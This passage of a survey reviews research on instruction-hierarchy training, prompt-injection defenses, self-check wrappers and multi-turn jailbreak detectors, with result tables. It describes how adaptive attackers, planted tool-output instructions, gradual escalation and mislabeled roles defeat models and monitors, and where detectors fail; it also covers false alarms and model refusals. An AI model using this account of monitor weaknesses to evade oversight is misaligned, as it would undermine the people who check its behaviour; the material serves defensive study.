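| Linear margin | 71.9% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| No margin (DPO) | 81.4% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
| Linear margin, no source embeddings | 67.7% | 81.0% | 57.6% |

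The bilateral margin beats ordinary DPO by only 2.4 points, and each was trained only once, so the difference could be chance. Its lower refusal rate is more impressive. Source embeddings did little for conflicts overall but apparently prevented the model from refusing any prompt that looked structured.

The prompts in the plain-text column have no rank markers, so they test the model outside its training distribution. Bolliger and Jäger take the high scores as evidence that the ability generalizes. The scores may also point to a weakness, because a model that gets 79% right with no markers must often infer rank from what the text says or where it appears, and an attacker can imitate both.

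A version trained on only three ranks, with platform, developer and individual settings merged into one, gives some support for this. It still handled most conflicts involving platform policy, whose content is easy to recognize. On conflicts between developer instructions and individual settings, which look alike, it was right 51% of the time.

Bolliger and Jäger also tested the models on four public benchmarks they had never trained on, where the bilateral version was slightly less resistant to TensorTrust attacks. All the tests were in English, and none used an adaptive attacker.

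### A rule or a collection of habits

The best argument that models learn a priority rule is that the training transfers to very different tasks. Training one model to swap the case of letters made it more careful with commands on a web page, and training another to answer "Yes" or "No" made it safer. Habits tied to particular words or topics would not easily transfer this way.

A model could score well on new subjects without learning the priority rule, simply by following the first instruction and distrusting later ones. This habit would work because, in most of these tests, the higher-ranked instruction comes first and the lower-ranked one contradicts it later. The role swap is a good test because a model with this habit would respond differently from one that had learned the rule. Of the work on these methods, only that of Wang and colleagues used the swap to diagnose a trained model.

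Evidence from inside the models also suggests that they learn habits rather than a priority rule. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes on identical text inside different role markers, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect. On real conversations, the probes still classified text by the role its style resembled, even when the markers indicated a different role. In 1,000 attempts to plant instructions in an agent's input, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

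A third possibility is that a model has learned the right rule but misjudges who wrote each part of the prompt. Marking the source more clearly, as methods that alter embeddings or position IDs do, would then help more than training on more examples of conflicts.

Results from tests with two or more ranks do not support a strong claim that training works. None of the 14 models in WhoWins followed two declared ranks in at least 95% of usable replies, and the best score on ManyIH-Bench, which uses up to twelve ranks, was 42.7%. Kariyappa and Suh also found that models failed more often when harmless exchanges separated the conflicting instructions. These studies show a weakness in models generally, but they did not test models trained with the methods described here and so cannot show whether those methods fail.

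Only Guo and colleagues report detailed results against attackers who adapt. They gave 127 people tasks from IH-Challenge and paid them for successful attacks, usually from a shared bounty of $510. Participants succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against GPT-5 Mini, averaging 33 attempts per task. They succeeded on only 11.7% against the trained version, despite averaging 52 attempts.

The model is still far from stable. If 17 attackers, the usual number assigned to a task type, each had an independent 11.7% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would succeed. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the weakest tasks. The model had also trained on these kinds of task, so unfamiliar ones could be harder to defend.

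Guo and colleagues then froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. The model could not learn in response, but a released model is in much the same position until its next update. Guo and colleagues suggest training the model and attacker together. None of the studies described here has trained a model this way and then tested it with both a role swap and a new attacker.

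## Checks and reminders added around the model

A school can't retrain the model behind its tutor, but it can reword the system message, repeat the rule against giving answers during the chat, or have software check each reply before the student gets it. Unlike a rule the model has learned, these additions work only while someone supplies them. If the tutor withholds answers only because a second program catches its mistakes, it will give answers away as soon as the school turns that program off. A test of the whole service measures the model and the additions together, so a good score doesn't show how the model would do alone.

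### Stronger wording

In IH-Benchmark, McCauley and colleagues wrote system rules in three versions. The first only states the rule, the second adds clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, and the third also prescribes the exact refusal to give. When users openly asked models to break the rule, average compliance with the rule was 78.3% for the first version, 93.2% for the second and 85.0% for the third.

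The third version also requires the scripted refusal, so the drop at the end does not show that models broke the original rule more often. For example, if a model is banned from using a word and told to reply "I can't discuss that," a reply of "Sorry, I'd rather not" obeys the ban but fails the test. Every pass on the third version requires following the original rule, so compliance with that rule was at least 85.0% and could have been above or below 93.2%.

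The same reasoning applies to individual models. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% with the second version to 41.1% with the third, but we can't tell from the scores how much of that drop came from getting the script wrong. Qwen 3 235B rose from 33.1% with the first version to 70.6% with the second and 82.0% with the third. Since 82.0% is a minimum, Qwen must have kept the original rule more often with the third version than with the second. A developer who adds a scripted refusal should therefore test the rule and the script separately.

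Warnings about tool output also helped on average. Models resisted planted instructions 63.4% of the time with no warning in the system message, 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one. But the effect varied widely between models. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 with reasoning and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had similar rates, 31.0% and 31.6%. With the detailed warning, Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%.

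The presentation of the planted instruction mattered less when the warning was stronger. Without a warning, models followed the intended order 14.8 points less often under the most elaborate presentation than under the plainest. With the detailed warning, the gap was 7.9 points.

Developers can also repeat a rule during a conversation, which helps when the rule was stated much earlier. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested reminders on models playing a character over a long chat. Restating the whole character description worked modestly better than a general reminder to stay in character, but the advantage was not statistically significant within either of the two groups of characters tested. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift in long conversations levelled off, and that reminders at set turns affected the level at which it settled.

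A general reminder can also backfire. Kariyappa and Suh added one after the user's message, telling the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction in any conflict. The reminder sharply reduced failures on format rules. When an attacker revised each attempt, it helped Gemma 4 31B, barely changed GPT-5.3 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse.

### Asking the model to check itself

To give a more specific warning, a system must first find the conflict. Models are good at this when it is their only task, as Gemma was with the English-only rule. Kariyappa and Suh built two checks on this ability, which run on the same model and need no extra training.

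The input check runs while the model is answering. A second copy of the model receives the same conversation and checks only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If it finds no conflict, the software sends the first copy's answer. If it finds one, the software discards the answer, adds a warning that describes the conflict, and restarts the model. For the tutor, the warning might instruct the model to follow the school's rule about answers and still help with the exercise.

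In the output check, the model drafts a reply, reviews it against the higher-ranked instructions, and rewrites it if it breaks one. If the tutor's draft ends with "x = −1", the rewrite could keep the explanation and cut the answer. This check can catch a model that decides correctly but then writes the wrong reply, an error the input check misses because it never examines the reply.

The output check reduced failures on format rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. These are relative reductions, so a model that broke 20 rules in 100 would still break about four after an 81% reduction. Results on safety rules were more mixed. Many of Claude's failures remained, often because the check approved refusals that quoted the phrase they were supposed to protect.

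Both checks were less effective against an adaptive attacker, a model that could revise its message up to eight times after seeing the replies. For GPT-5.3, the input check cut successful attacks by 45% and the output check by 30%. The attacker may not account for the whole difference, because these tests used tasks from IH-Challenge and the earlier ones used IHEval.

The two checks also failed in different ways. The input check flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model broke the rule despite being warned. The output check flagged far fewer, so it often approved a draft that broke the rule. Better detection would therefore help the output check but do little for the input check.

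The next table shows how often each check detected a real conflict in the user's message and how often it gave a false warning.

| Model and type of rule | Input check: conflicts found | Input check: needless warnings | Output check: conflicts found | Output check: needless warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, format | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3, format | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
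| Claude Sonnet 4.6, format | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, safety | 96.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3, safety | 93.0% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, safety | 79.3% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 20.8% |

A needless warning from the output check does not always spoil the answer, because the model decides separately whether the draft needs rewriting. Kariyappa and Suh report the effect on harmless prompts only for Gemma, where the share of correct replies fell slightly, from 98.4% to 97.9% with the input check and to 98.3% with the output check.

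The checks slow responses. On harmless prompts, Gemma's median response took 46.8 seconds without a check, 54.8 with the input check (17% longer) and 69.4 with the output check (48% longer). These prompts contained no conflict, so the figures don't include the extra time for a restart or a rewrite. A school might accept the longer wait for a tutor that marks essays overnight, but probably not for one that chats with a class.

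### Correct labels

Both checks rank instructions by their role labels. A hierarchy can't protect against untrusted text if the surrounding software labels that text with a trusted role. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the software around coding agents can do this. Neither stronger wording nor a second copy of the model that receives the same wrong label solves the problem. The software has to keep track of where text came from whenever it passes that text on.

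### Safety summaries

The input and output checks look for a conflict with a stated rule, but a conversation can become dangerous even when no single message breaks one. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines such a case by three conditions: the conversation as a whole violates a policy, every exchange scores below the alarm threshold when judged alone, and a score that accounts for the history exceeds its own threshold.

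In May 2026, OpenAI described two changes to ChatGPT that address this problem for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It trained the model to consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting a later request. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry such signs from one conversation to another. A separate model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

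OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. Within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

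The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later, unrelated chat. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary replies worse, but it doesn't measure how often a mistaken summary makes ChatGPT too cautious.

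### Detectors built for single prompts

Another approach is to run a separate detector that gives each conversation a risk score. Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts, to conversations. GradSafe calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing to a prompt, then compares the direction of that change with the direction typical of unsafe prompts. Sheta and colleagues scored the user's messages in groups and took the highest score in each conversation.

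With groups of three messages, the detector reached an AUC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic, but only 0.76 when they were real chats of similar length to the attacks. The alarm threshold chosen on synthetic chats transferred even less well, flagging 9% of those chats and 91% of the real ones. Some of the real chats contained attempted jailbreaks, so a few of these alarms may have been correct, but not nearly enough to make the threshold usable.

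Using more of the conversation did not help much, as the AUC scores against real chats show.

| Attacks and model | One message at a time | Three messages | All user messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful gradual escalation, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On Llama, adding harmless messages seems to have again diluted the signal from the one that revealed the attack. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, though its scores were all close to chance. The 0.31 in the second row is the most worrying score, because it means the detector usually rated ordinary chats as more dangerous than successful attacks. The detector read only the user's messages, which in these attacks were often calm and formal, while the harmful content appeared in the model's replies.

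### Detectors that follow a conversation's course

A detector can instead look at how a conversation develops. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) converted each message into a point in space and measured the path through these points, including its length, direction and how often it doubled back. Simple classifiers using these measurements separated successful from failed escalating attacks with an AUC of 0.99.

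Nearly all of that came from conversation length. Failed attacks ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared conversations cut to the same length, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. It was already 0.61 after two turns, which might leave time to intervene. But the study compared attacks only with other attacks, so it can't show how many ordinary conversations the method would flag.

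Conversation length can also distort comparisons with harmless conversations. Mishra and colleagues point out that in CoSafe, a common test set, every gradual attack has three user messages and all other conversations have one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score.

They therefore compared three detectors on 972 conversations with three user messages each. All the attacks were written by people.

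| Detector | AUC on human-written attacks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 0.997 |
| Mishra and colleagues' detector, trained on synthetic conversations | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3, small version | 0.695 |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard both scored about 1.0 on synthetic conversations, so the gap between them did not show up there. Even the scores on the human-written test may be too high, because the attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, and a detector could partly be recognizing which collection a conversation came from.

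*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results on a large, varied test. Its detector summarizes each message as a list of numbers. A second stage compares the summaries from up to 24 turns and can look back at particular words in any of those turns. On 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a judge, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

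When the researchers replaced the second stage with a simple average of the summaries, the detector caught only 75.6% of attacks and its false alarm rate rose to 4.6%. An average can hide the few messages that matter, as averaging over tokens did in the Gemini probes, so reading the whole conversation is not enough.

The comparison with Claude is somewhat uneven because the smaller detector had been trained on 98,626 conversations that covered similar kinds of attack. The authors, who work for the security company Zscaler, leave attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

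### False alarms when harm is rare

A detector's misses let harmful conversations through, while its false alarms make the service worse for everyone else. How many of its alarms are correct depends heavily on how common harmful conversations are. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of hidden intentions in models' replies, gives the standard formula. If a share π of conversations is harmful,

share of alarms that are correct = (share of harmful caught × π) / (share of harmful caught × π + share of harmless flagged × (1 − π)).

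In the test by Hu and colleagues, 41.7% of the conversations were attacks, probably a far higher share than a real service would see. This table applies their detector's rates, 92.1% and 2.8%, to 100,000 conversations. The three lower shares of attacks are illustrations, not estimates for any real service.

| Harmful share | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Alarms that are correct |
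|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.7% | 38,406 | 3,294 | 1,632 | 95.9% |
| 10% | 9,210 | 790 | 2,520 | 78.5% |
| 1% | 921 | 79 | 2,772 | 24.9% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 8 | 2,797 | 3.2% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but in the last one it flags about 30 harmless conversations for every harmful one. For half of its flags in that row to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2.8% to about 0.09%.

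The 2.8% rate may differ in real use. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several detectors to flag 1% of ordinary prompts from one public collection, but with the same settings they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from another. The rate could also be lower, since Hu and colleagues deliberately included harmless conversations that resemble attacks.

A second check on the flagged conversations would help. If it had the same two rates as the first check and made its mistakes independently, it would again flag about 85 of the 92 harmful conversations in the last row and 78 of the 2,797 harmless ones, so 52% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The number of missed harmful conversations would rise from 8 to 15. Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same conversations, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

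What happens after an alarm matters as much as how many alarms there are. If each alarm ends the conversation, 2,797 people lose help they should have had, but if it only prompts a more careful reply or a second check, most of them may not notice.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because conversations that raise no alarm usually aren't reviewed. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot, clinicians reviewed 600 conversations chosen at random from 20,000, without knowing the results of the automatic checks. If a review of that size finds no misses, a standard rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3/600, or 0.5%, of all conversations contain a missed risk. That limit is useful when risk is fairly common, but if only 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a detector could miss all of them and still meet it.
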